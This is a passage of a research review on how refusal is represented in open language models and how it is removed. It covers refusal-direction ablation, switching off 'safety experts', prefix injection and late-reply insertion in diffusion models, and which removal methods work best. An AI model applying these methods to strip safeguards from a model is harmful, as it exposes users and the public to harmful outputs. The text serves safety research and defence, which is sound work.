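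Three models are too few to establish the trade-off as a general rule. The researchers trained each version only once, and repeated tests of the same finished model gave different results. Between two test runs of the ORPO version of Gemma, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance. The ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5 per cent on the exam in one baseline run and 57.0 per cent in another. The trade-off describes these nine models reasonably well, but it might not hold for a different method or a second run of the same one.

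### Why refusal gathers in one direction

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation for why so many models have a single refusal direction. Example refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words, and this repetition teaches the model to respond to every harmful request with nearly the same change in its activations. Labunets tested the idea on the chat version of OLMo-2-1B, which is just below the 2B to 8B range.

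The argument starts with the first token of an example refusal. A network scores each possible next token by comparing its last activation with a list of numbers for that token, w. Training on a refusal that begins with the token r pushes the last activation by an amount proportional to

w(r) − Σ p(k) w(k)

The sum is the average of all the tokens' lists, weighted by the probability p(k) that the model currently gives each token. If every refusal begins with "I", w(r) is the same in every example, so requests about poisons, fraud and hacking all push the activations in much the same direction. The directions differ when the refusals begin in different ways.

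Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank. Any set of activation changes can be broken down into separate directions at right angles to one another, each with a strength s. With the strongest listed first,

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

The stable rank is 1 if all the changes lie along one line and 4 if they are spread equally across four directions. If the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, it is 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction is much stronger than the other two. For the opening tokens, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1.25 if 80 per cent of refusals begin the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common.

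For 60 harmful requests, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from each harmful one and found that the differences had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. Small training steps on the first token of a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps on other text moved them the opposite way. The match was partial beyond that main direction. In the base model, removing any one direction had little effect. A direction whose removal mattered appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and removing it had a larger effect in the later checkpoints, which had also gone through preference training.

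Real safety data are repetitive enough for this to matter. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three collections of safety examples with ordinary replies in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. Distinct two-word sequences made up 4.8 to 15.2 per cent of the replies in the three safety collections and 20.5 per cent of the ordinary replies. They also found that Llama-3.2-1B refused more harmless requests as the share of safety data in its training rose, so repetition may have contributed to the over-refusal in Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

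Labunets tested whether variety makes refusals harder to remove by training OLMo-2-1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets compared the first checkpoint of each version that refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. Versions with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed the refusal direction. Across training, the largest loss was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

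That is a difference of seven questions out of 40, in one small model. Losing 37.5 points is still a serious failure. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because Labunets calculated each direction from the same questions used to test its removal. But the test removed only one direction, and an attacker could remove several. Varied wording may also leave a shared core, like the one Joad and colleagues found across different kinds of refusal.

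Varying the openings would take a developer very little effort, so it is worth trying even on this evidence. The result matters more as an explanation of where the refusal direction comes from. If repeated wording helps create it, the direction is partly a product of the training examples, and a developer could change it without changing the architecture.

### How much of the difference between models is training?

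By a rough estimate from the nine-model table, the choice of base model mattered about as much as the choice between the two kinds of fine-tuning, and on WildJailbreak it mattered more. This comparison leaves out ORPO, which used different data. Average attack success on WildJailbreak differed by 2 points between the two methods and by 11 points between the best and worst models. For over-refusal, the gaps were 30 points between methods and 33 between models. With ORPO included, the gap between models on WildJailbreak was 10 points, and the gap between methods was 28 points before rounding, with average attack success of 42 per cent after plain fine-tuning and 15 per cent after ORPO. The different data may explain part of that larger gap between methods.

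Nguyen and colleagues attribute such differences between models to architecture. Their models are all dense transformers, with 32 layers in Llama, 42 in Gemma and 36 in Qwen, but they also come from three developers who pretrained them on different text. The researchers also suggest that Gemma-2-9B's refusal directions may behave differently because Google trained it by distillation from a larger model, which would be an effect of training rather than architecture.

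Differences in pretraining can be enough to make models respond differently to the same later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B and changed only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on text about safety. After identical fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The copies had the same architecture, and a standard test before the preference training would not have distinguished them.

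Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that better training can shrink the differences between models. They trained four base models in the same sequence of stages and attacked them with 20 kinds of jailbreak. The final stage combined reasoning with preference training, a combination Nguyen and colleagues did not try.

| Average attack success (Hu and colleagues) | Safety fine-tuning | With reasoning | With reasoning and preferences |
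|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 30.2% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

The best and worst models were 21 points apart after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but only about 2 points apart with reasoning. Some narrowing is inevitable as rates approach zero, but Mistral went from the worst result to one of the best with no change to its design. Someone who saw only the ordinary fine-tuning results might have blamed Mistral's architecture.

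The amount of training also matters. Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned five released chat models of 2B to 9B on school mathematics, using six methods. The results clustered by model after 25,000 tokens of training, but had begun to cluster by method after 400,000. The researchers attributed the early clustering to architecture, but the models also already had their developers' safety training, which so little fine-tuning would not have erased.

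Most of the differences attributed to architecture among these models could therefore come from training. In these experiments, changing the training shifted refusal rates by as much as the families differed from each other, and no result requires an architectural explanation. We can't measure exactly how much training and architecture each contribute, because nobody has pretrained the Llama, Gemma and Qwen designs on the same text. The three designs are also very similar, so the results are weak evidence about networks that replace attention with another mechanism.

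## Falcon-Mamba-7B and other designs that are not standard transformers

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models that Nguyen and colleagues trained all use attention, apply all their parameters to every token and write replies from left to right. Other open chat models of similar size each lack one of these features. Falcon-Mamba-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, has no attention. Ai2's OLMoE uses less than a fifth of its parameters for each token. LLaDA-8B fills in the words of a reply in no fixed order. If refusal depended on the standard design, it should look different in these models, and the methods that remove it from standard transformers might fail on them.

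### How each design carries information from earlier words

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Mamba and RWKV instead keep a running summary, called the state, so their computation grows only in proportion to length, as *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) explains.

Mamba is a state-space model, and it updates its state with a selective scan. For each token, a layer takes an input x and computes

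new state = exp(ΔA) × old state + ΔB × x

output = C × new state + D × x

A and D stay the same after training, while the layer computes B, C and the step size Δ for each token. Suppose A is −1, B is 1, and the old state and the input are both 1. With a step size of 0.1, the layer keeps 90 per cent of the old state and adds 0.1, so the state hardly changes. With a step size of 2, it keeps 14 per cent and adds 2, so nearly all of the new state comes from the current token. The scan is called "selective" because B, C and Δ depend on the token. Earlier state-space models used the same values for every token, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). A Mamba layer also contains a convolution, which mixes in information from nearby earlier tokens.

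*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes RWKV as alternating between time mixing and channel mixing modules. Time mixing updates the running state, while channel mixing does much the same job as a transformer's MLP. Both also blend each token's activation with the previous token's, which is called token shift.

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid. Most of its layers use Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, with attention blocks at regular intervals. It has only two sets of attention weights, which it reuses at different depths. Developers build hybrids partly because they perform well. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) found that an 8B hybrid beat the corresponding transformer on all 12 standard language tasks when both were trained on 3.5 trillion tokens.

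All these designs have a residual stream, so researchers can look for a refusal direction in any of them with the procedure Arditi and colleagues used, although it may not work.

### Where Falcon-Mamba registers harm

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B in most detail and used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for comparison. They first looked for the parts of a Falcon-Mamba layer that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For each part, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that scores a request using a weighted sum of that part's activations.

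They measured the probes with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The harmful and harmless requests had similar wording and sentence structure, so a probe that used only these surface features had an AUROC of 0.54.

| Part of the Falcon-Mamba layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
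| Step size (Δ) | 0.95 |
| B | 0.79 |
| C | 0.78 |
| Block output, before it joins the residual stream | 0.99 |

The step size, which has no counterpart in a transformer, doesn't seem to control refusal. When Bosco and Srinivasan replaced it with a constant, the model refused 23 of 24 requests, compared with 22 before. Whether a request was harmful remained just as easy to read from the block output, so that information must also reach the output by other routes.

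Probes could also detect harmful requests from the step size in five base Mamba models, from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. State-space models, like transformers, therefore seem to learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones during pretraining.

To prevent jailbreaks, the researchers added a refusal direction to the activations. This worked well when they calculated the direction from the block output, but at the strengths they normally used, a direction calculated from the residual stream produced broken, repetitive text. It made no difference where they added the direction. With the block-output direction, 6 per cent of attacks succeeded whether they added it at the block output or in the residual stream.

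They conclude that refusal has to be read from a layer's own output, before it is added to the residual stream. That is probably too strong. Directions from the residual stream did reduce attacks in Falcon-Mamba and Llama over a narrow range of low strengths, and Arditi and colleagues found working directions in the residual stream of all 13 of their models. A layer's own output may just be the easiest place to find a usable direction.

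### Rotating one model's activations onto another's

Comparing raw activations would not show whether Falcon-Mamba represents harm in the same way as a transformer, because the hundredth number in a Llama activation has no particular connection to the hundredth in Falcon-Mamba. A refusal direction copied from one model to another without adjustment was almost at right angles to the second model's own refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.01.

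Bosco and Srinivasan therefore gave two models the same prompts and searched for the rotation that best matched one set of activations to the other. If S holds the first model's activations and T the second's, they looked for the R that minimises

‖RS − T‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The condition on R means it can turn the whole space but can't stretch or squash it, so all lengths and angles stay the same.

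For example, suppose one model's activation is (2, 0) for a harmful request and (0, 1) for a harmless one, while another model's activations are (0, 2) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn matches both pairs exactly. If the second model's activations were instead (0, 2) and (0, 1), they would lie on the same line, and no rotation could match them because the first model's activations are at right angles. A flexible map could match them by squashing the whole space onto that line, so it can produce a match between models that have little in common. In the real experiment, a flexible map gave even a random direction from one model a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the other's refusal direction.

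The researchers trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba and tested it on new requests. It scored an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. When they fitted the rotation with activations from mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. They also fitted the probe and rotation without one category of request and tested them on that category. On the hardest category, discrimination, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78.

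This is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it appears. A rotation can align any one direction with any other. Because the prompts included harmful and harmless requests, the best rotation would tend to align the two models' harm directions even if little else matched. Randomly mismatching the prompts would also disrupt that alignment.

A map that had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction would produce a probe nearly identical to Falcon-Mamba's own, so the two would succeed and fail on the same categories. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that they would not. They also had to rescale every dimension before fitting the rotation, which reintroduces some of the stretching that a rotation is supposed to exclude. Without rescaling, removing the transferred refusal direction had almost no effect.

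The experiment shows that both models separate harmful from harmless requests along a direction, and that a set of shared prompts is enough to translate one model's direction into the other's. The two models may still understand harm differently.

### Removing refusal without attention

Removing the refusal direction is the more relevant test of whether safety is removable. The researchers rotated a transformer's refusal direction into each of three other designs, removed it there, and counted harmful answers to plain requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. As a control, they removed a random direction that had gone through the same rotation.

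| Model and place of removal | Harmful answers before | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mixing output | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

These directions came from Llama-3.1-8B. A direction from Mistral-7B had nearly the same effect on Falcon-Mamba, raising harmful answers to 45.0 per cent. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own direction raised them to 41.5 per cent. The similar results are unsurprising because the rotated directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own. In related tests, removing the transformers' own directions produced harmful answers to 50.5 per cent of requests in Llama and 50.0 per cent in Mistral, so Falcon-Mamba's refusals were not much harder to remove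 than those of the transformers. The edited Falcon-Mamba still wrote coherent text.

The result for RWKV-6 is less clear because removing a random direction also weakened refusal considerably. Removing the transferred direction had a larger effect, and the difference was too big to be explained by chance, but much of RWKV-6's refusal seems to break under almost any disturbance at that point. This would have been missed by searching for refusal phrases, because many replies opened with an apology and then either gave the harmful help or lapsed into repetition. Under that method, only 0.7 per cent of replies counted as failures after the random removal and 28.3 per cent after the transferred one.

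In Zamba2, nearly all the effect of removing the direction came from the Mamba layers. Removing it from the attention output alone had an effect too small to distinguish from chance. A hybrid's refusals may depend mainly on its recurrent layers, but Zamba2 was the only hybrid in the study, and Zamba2 and RWKV-6 each have only one safety-trained release.

Bosco and Srinivasan also built a defence that checks each prompt once and, if the prompt looks harmful, pushes the model's activations along the refusal direction throughout the reply. On Falcon-Mamba, this cut the success rate of prefix injection, a jailbreak that gets the model to open with words of agreement, from 98.0 to 5.0 per cent. The success rate of role-play attacks fell from 81.5 to 30.0 per cent.

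The researchers acknowledge that the push works no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector is triggered. When compared directly, both methods stopped every attack and refused about the same share of harmless prompts from a difficult test set, 46.3 per cent with the push and 47.5 per cent with the fixed message. The push is useful as evidence that the direction controls refusal, but it adds no protection beyond what the detector already provides.

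Bosco and Srinivasan note that their procedure could also help someone with the weights remove refusals, mainly from state-space and hybrid models, for which removal methods are less established.

### Mixture-of-experts models and their "safety experts"

In a mixture-of-experts model, several experts usually replace the single MLP in each layer, and a component called a router selects which of them to use for each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters determine how much computation each token takes. OLMoE has 6.9 billion parameters in total but only 1.3 billion active, because each of its 16 layers uses 8 of 64 experts per token. It therefore falls within the 2B to 8B range only if total parameters are counted.

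If refusal depended on a few experts, somebody could remove it by switching them off. To test this, *SAFEx* (2025) recorded which experts four models used for harmful requests and for jailbreak versions of the same requests. Experts used consistently for the plain requests but not for the jailbreaks were the most likely to be responsible for refusals. The study then prevented the router from choosing them. All four models have more than 8 billion parameters in total, though three have about 3 billion active parameters.

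| Model | Active / total parameters | Experts switched off | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 2.7B / 14.3B | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 2.8B / 16.4B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3B / 30.5B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.9B / 46.7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Switching off 12 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts lowered refusal by about 20 points, a large drop for so few experts. But every model kept most of its refusals, so these experts contribute to refusal but are not solely responsible for it. The choice of experts also matters. *SAFEx* selected the 12 Qwen3 experts by repeating the count on many samples of requests and keeping those that always ranked highly. A simpler method selected 15 experts, and switching them off lowered refusal by only 7 points.

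*SAFEx* also concludes that mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 percentage points and that of the dense Qwen3-32B by 27.8. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The refusal rate of Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, fell by 23.8 points, less than the dense model's, although Mixtral also refused less to begin with.

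*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tested the refusal direction instead, in models including OLMoE. Subtracting this direction from the residual stream made OLMoE, Mixtral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B give harmful answers to between 66 and 94 per cent of requests, depending on the model and system prompt. The method worked even though the router's choice of experts changes.

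They then calculated a separate direction from each expert's output. Subtracting the direction of the best expert anywhere in the network achieved, on average, 78 per cent of the full direction's attack success. Excluding harmful answers that the models gave before any edit lowers this only to about 73 per cent. In OLMoE without a system prompt, subtracting one expert's direction raised harmful answers from 64 to 91 per cent, as much as subtracting the full direction did.

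Finding the refusal direction in one expert's output does not show that this expert causes the refusals. Every expert in a layer receives the same residual stream, so an expert's output may contain the direction even if the model would still refuse without that expert. The two kinds of evidence are consistent if the refusal signal is present in many places, so that one expert is enough to find it but switching off a few does not remove it.

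The usual way of finding safety experts also looks unreliable. Marbut and colleagues compared experts that the router favoured for harmful or harmless requests with randomly chosen ones. The favoured experts provided more effective directions than the random ones in GPT-OSS, but not in OLMoE or Mixtral. *RASET* (2026) adds that methods based on the model's predicted refusals may pick experts that affect only the stock wording of a refusal or the general quality of the text.

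According to *SafeStart* (2026), several later studies have nevertheless removed refusals by editing or redirecting a few experts. *SafeStart* itself examines how safety can be lost by accident. To speed up a mixture-of-experts model, an operator may run it with fewer experts per token than its developer intended, for example four to six in OLMoE instead of eight. *SafeStart* treats the resulting loss of refusals as an overlooked drawback of the faster setting. Dense models have no equivalent setting, so this risk does come from the design.

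### Diffusion models, which can start anywhere in a reply

LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B are diffusion language models. They have transformer layers, but they generate a reply by filling in a row of blanks rather than writing from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions blank. Each prediction takes the whole row into account, so words near the end of a reply can influence words near the beginning. Developers train such a model by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having it predict them.

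An ordinary chat model writes its reply from beginning to end, so training it to open with a refusal determines most of what follows. A diffusion model may fill in a later part of the reply first, or a user may supply that part. The model then fills in the blanks to fit the existing text, so an opening refusal may never appear or may have little effect on the rest.

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how far into generation the effect of safety training reaches in two LLaDA chat models. They repeated the comparison of chat and base models that Qi and colleagues had made for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but followed the order in which the model filled the blanks. The chat models' predictions differed strongly from the base model's in the first few steps and much less afterwards, whether the models filled blanks from left to right, most certain first or at random. Safety training had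 mostly changed the early steps, wherever in the reply they fell.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated the effect of timing from that of position. Before the model filled in any blanks, they placed a fixed sentence at one of five points in the reply. Chat models received a sentence agreeing to help with a harmful request, and base models received a short refusal. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

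| Where the sentence stood | LLaDA chat, agreement | Dream chat, agreement | LLaDA base, refusal | Dream base, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the opening | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| An eighth of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
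| Three-quarters of the way in | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In diffusion models, the opening of the reply is still the weakest point, as it is in an ordinary transformer. A sentence much later in the reply can also undo a refusal, though how well this works varies a great deal between models. In LLaDA, an agreement placed three-quarters of the way through produced harmful text in almost 30 per cent of replies. In Dream, which generates text in the same general way, a sentence in the second half had barely any effect.

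Wang, Shi and colleagues found that refusal words appeared among LLaDA's predictions in 98 per cent of unsafe replies, but the model kept them in only 4.1 per cent. In safe replies, it kept them 98 per cent of the time. They propose a rule that locks in a refusal when it appears early and persists. The rule lowered attack success without retraining, but anyone running a downloaded model can leave it out.

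### The refusal direction in diffusion models

Diffusion models also have a refusal direction. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removed it from LLaDA-8B at every denoising step, and the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97 per cent to zero. The share of replies that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 99 to 16 per cent. Most of the effect came from the early steps, which is consistent with the evidence about where safety training acts.

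In an ordinary transformer, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so tokens before the user's request can't contain information about it. LLaDA's tokens also attend to later ones, so the researchers were able to find an almost equally effective direction in the formatting tokens that precede the request.

A direction calculated from English prompts also worked on Chinese ones, reducing refusals from 97 to 1 per cent. But LLaDA's direction had no effect in Llama-3-8B, which Shnaidman and colleagues take as a sign that safety representations depend on architecture. Their test can't support that conclusion, because any two separately trained networks, including two transformers, may arrange their activations differently, and they copied the direction across without rotating it to account for this. Bosco and Srinivasan's unadjusted directions didn't match between models either.

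### Better training for diffusion models

Jeung and colleagues provide the best evidence that training can remove the weakness of diffusion models. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to replace a whole harmful answer with a refusal. Their method, A2D, blanks out random words in harmful answers and trains the model to fill each blank with the marker that normally ends a text. It also trains the model to fill blanks in safe replies with the original words, so that it doesn't stop when nothing is wrong. Because the blanks can fall anywhere, the model learns to stop at any point in a reply and at any stage of filling it in.

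The researchers applied both methods to the released chat models and measured how well several attacks worked. The last column gives results for an attack that surrounds the blanks with harmful text and was designed for diffusion models.

| Model and added training | Plain requests | PAIR | Reply already started | Text placed throughout the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 14.6% | 77.5% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
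| LLaDA, ordinary refusal training | 5.0% | 65.4% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaDA, A2D | 2.1% | 12.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Dream, none | 0.2% | 11.0% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Dream, ordinary refusal training | 0.0% | 31.9% | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| Dream, A2D | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Additional standard refusal training barely affected the attack designed for diffusion models, but A2D nearly eliminated it without changing the architecture. LLaDA's average score on general ability tests went from 66.6 to 66.2, and Jeung and colleagues report no refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These tests cover prompts and supplied text, so they don't measure whether someone could remove the new behaviour by editing the weights or training the model further.

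### Unusual designs or too little safety training?

Models with unusual designs often come from small teams or research projects, and some have had little safety training, so their failures may not be due to their architecture. OLMoE gave harmful answers to 64 per cent of requests before Marbut and colleagues edited it, and to 35 per cent even with a system prompt telling it to refuse. GPT-OSS, which is also a mixture of experts, gave harmful answers to only 10 per cent without a system prompt. Marbut and colleagues attribute OLMoE's results to weaker safety training.

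The same is true of diffusion models. MMaDA-8B, another model that Shnaidman and colleagues tested, refused only 26 per cent of harmful requests with nothing removed, while LLaDA-8B refused 97 per cent.

Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model from Mistral, is the clearest case of a state-space model that can recognise harmful requests but rarely refuses them. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe separated harmful from harmless requests in it perfectly. Pushing its activations along the supposed refusal direction never made it refuse, and strong pushes only garbled the text, because the model had learned hardly any refusal behaviour to strengthen. Falcon-Mamba has a similar design and usually refuses, so a selective scan does not prevent a model from learning to refuse.

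Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't follow architecture either. Without a defence, prefix injection succeeded 98.0 per cent of the time on both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral-7B, 47.5 per cent on RWKV-6, 31.7 per cent on Zamba2 and 25.0 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The two transformers, Mistral and Llama, are at opposite ends of that range. Falcon-Mamba's failure also suggests that safety training can be shallow in a model without attention, as would be expected if prefix injection works because models tend to continue text consistently.

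A model's design affects how refusal can fail. Only a mixture of experts can have experts switched off or too few of them run, and in a diffusion model, text late in a reply can change what comes before it. RWKV-6's sensitivity to random disturbances could be another such effect, but the evidence comes from a single safety-trained model, so that model's training could equally be the cause.

No one has shown that any of these designs makes refusal harder to remove. Removing one direction worked to some extent in every design the researchers tried, provided the model had learned to refuse. It is still unclear whether some design would retain refusals better if it received the same safety training as a transformer.

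## Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B: whether newer releases keep more of their refusals

Qwen3.5-4B combines recurrent layers with attention, another design on which established ways of removing refusal might fail. It is also 17 months newer than Qwen2.5-7B, a standard transformer from September 2024. The developer of one removal method reports that deleting a refusal direction works easily on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. If that is right, model developers may be making refusal harder to remove, perhaps without intending to. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested the claim on these two Qwen models and on four larger pairs.

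### How much refusal survived

Young gave each model 972 harmful requests before and after editing. WildGuard, a model that Ai2 trained to detect refusals and harmful content, classified each reply as a refusal or not.

There were two classes of edits. Direction-based removal finds a refusal direction and stops the model from writing along it. Optimisation-based removal adjusts the weights until the layers respond to harmful requests much as they do to harmless ones, without looking for a direction. All edits had the same limit on how much they could change the start of the model's replies to harmless requests.

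| Requests refused (Young) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.1% | 88.5% | +16.4 points |
| After basic direction-based removal | 20.6% | 54.6% | +34.1 points |
| After optimisation-based removal | 4.7% | 18.9% | +14.2 points |

Under three other direction-based methods, Qwen2.5-7B still refused between 12.2 and 52.6 per cent of requests, and Qwen3.5-4B refused between 18.0 and 73.8 per cent. The newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, kept more of its refusals under all five methods.

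The edits did little damage to either model. No edited version lost more than about 3 points on any of five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Qwen3.5-4B's refusals were harder to remove, but they were not closely tied to its general ability.

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can try several methods and keep the best result, so the relevant figures are the lowest ones, 4.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B. The 54.6 per cent that survived the basic method would protect Qwen3.5-4B only from someone who tried no other method.

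### Allowing for the newer model's head start

Qwen3.5-4B refused more requests than Qwen2.5-7B before anyone edited it, so some of the later gap may be left over from that head start. Young therefore calculated

adjusted difference = difference after editing − difference before editing

This is 34.1 − 16.4 = 17.7 points for basic direction-based removal and 14.2 − 16.4 = −2.2 points for optimisation-based removal. On this measure, the newer model resisted the basic method better than the older model did, but resisted the optimisation-based method slightly less well.

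The negative figure is easy to misread. If an edit removed every refusal from both models, the difference after editing would be zero and the adjusted difference would be −16.4, so the newer model would look much easier to edit even though both had ended up the same. Dividing each model's refusal rate after editing by its rate before editing avoids this problem. By this measure, the newer model kept more of its refusals under both methods. After optimisation-based removal, the older model kept about 7 per cent of its original refusal rate and the newer model about 21 per cent. After the basic method, the older model kept 29 per cent and the newer model 62 per cent.

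The newer model's head start also came disproportionately from one kind of request. Of the 972 requests, 200 asked for malicious code and came from a collection that Young had helped to compile. Before editing, the newer model's refusal rate was 43.0 points higher than the older model's on these requests, but only 9.5 points higher on the other 772. After optimisation-based removal, the gap was 0.5 points on the code requests and 17.7 on the rest. Leaving out the code requests therefore changes the adjusted difference from negative to positive, at 17.7 − 9.5 = 8.2 points.

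### A second run

Each edit came from an automated search that makes some random choices. Young repeated the search for all five methods on both small models, and every refusal rate changed, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The gap after optimisation-based removal fell from 14.2 points to zero.

From these repeats, Young estimated that a single result has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two models has a larger standard deviation, 9.2 × √2 or about 13 points, because both results vary. The 34.1-point gap after the basic method is more than twice that and is unlikely to be chance. The adjusted gap of 17.7 points and the 14.2-point gap after optimisation-based removal could both be chance. There is reasonable evidence that the basic method leaves more refusals in the newer model, but no good evidence that the most effective edits do.

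Even a reliable gap wouldn't show that Alibaba had improved its safety training. Qwen3.5-4B has just over half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, its layers work differently, and it can process images. Its developers may also have trained it on the public test questions that make up most of the 972 requests, since those questions were available by then. Any of these differences could affect how many refusals a model keeps after an edit.

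Young also switched off Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers may arrive at a refusal differently, so the results may not hold for the model as people normally run it.

### Four larger pairs

The larger pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, above the 2B to 8B range, but they show whether the small pair is typical. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column gives the average across direction-based methods.

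| Older and newer model (Young) | Unedited | After direction-based removal | After optimisation-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

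In the four larger pairs, no newer model kept more refusals than the older one under every method. The newer Mistral model refused 17.9 percentage points more requests than the older one before editing, but their refusal rates were almost the same afterwards.

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but direction-based removal left far more refusals in the newer one, Olmo-3.1-32B. The gap appeared with both the public requests and the code requests, and a second judge found it too. Young suggests that more varied refusal openings might explain the gap, as in Labunets's experiment with OLMo-2-1B, but did not measure whether Olmo-3.1-32B's refusals are more varied. The resistance was specific to direction-based removal, since optimisation-based removal left Olmo-3.1-32B refusing only 10.8 per cent of requests.

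Gemma-4-31B is a more extreme case. Optimisation-based removal reduced its refusals to 0.6 per cent, but the basic direction-based method did not reduce them at all. The model refused 89.3 per cent of requests before that edit and 90.1 per cent after. Anyone who had tried only the basic method might have concluded that Google had built refusal into the model.

After optimisation-based removal, the newer model in the larger Qwen pair refused 40.4 per cent of requests, compared with 6.1 per cent for the older one. This result is tentative because Young used only one such edit per model. Another version of Qwen3.8-27B, edited by the same method but published by someone else, refused only 26.4 per cent.

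If the larger models vary between runs as much as the small ones, most of the differences in the table could be chance. Young modelled that variation in two ways, and the only increase in refusal that stood out under both was in the OLMo pair after direction-based removal. A release date is therefore a poor guide to how well a model's refusals will survive, and the result depends on which models and method the tester chooses.

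### When normalisation puts the direction back

Some of the apparent robustness of the Gemma and OLMo models in this study arises because the edit does not suit their design. These models normalise the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. They rescale the output to a standard size, then multiply each of its numbers by a separate learned factor, called a gain. A direction-based edit removes the refusal direction before this normalisation, and unequal gains can put some of it back.

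Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and part of an edited layer produces (4, −3). The dot product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0, so the output has no component along the refusal direction. Now suppose the gains are 2 and 1. Leaving aside the rescaling, which changes only the length, the output becomes (8, −3). Its dot product with the refusal direction is 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × (−3) = 2.4, so the model adds a component of 2.4 along that direction to the residual stream. If the two gains were equal, the dot product would stay zero.

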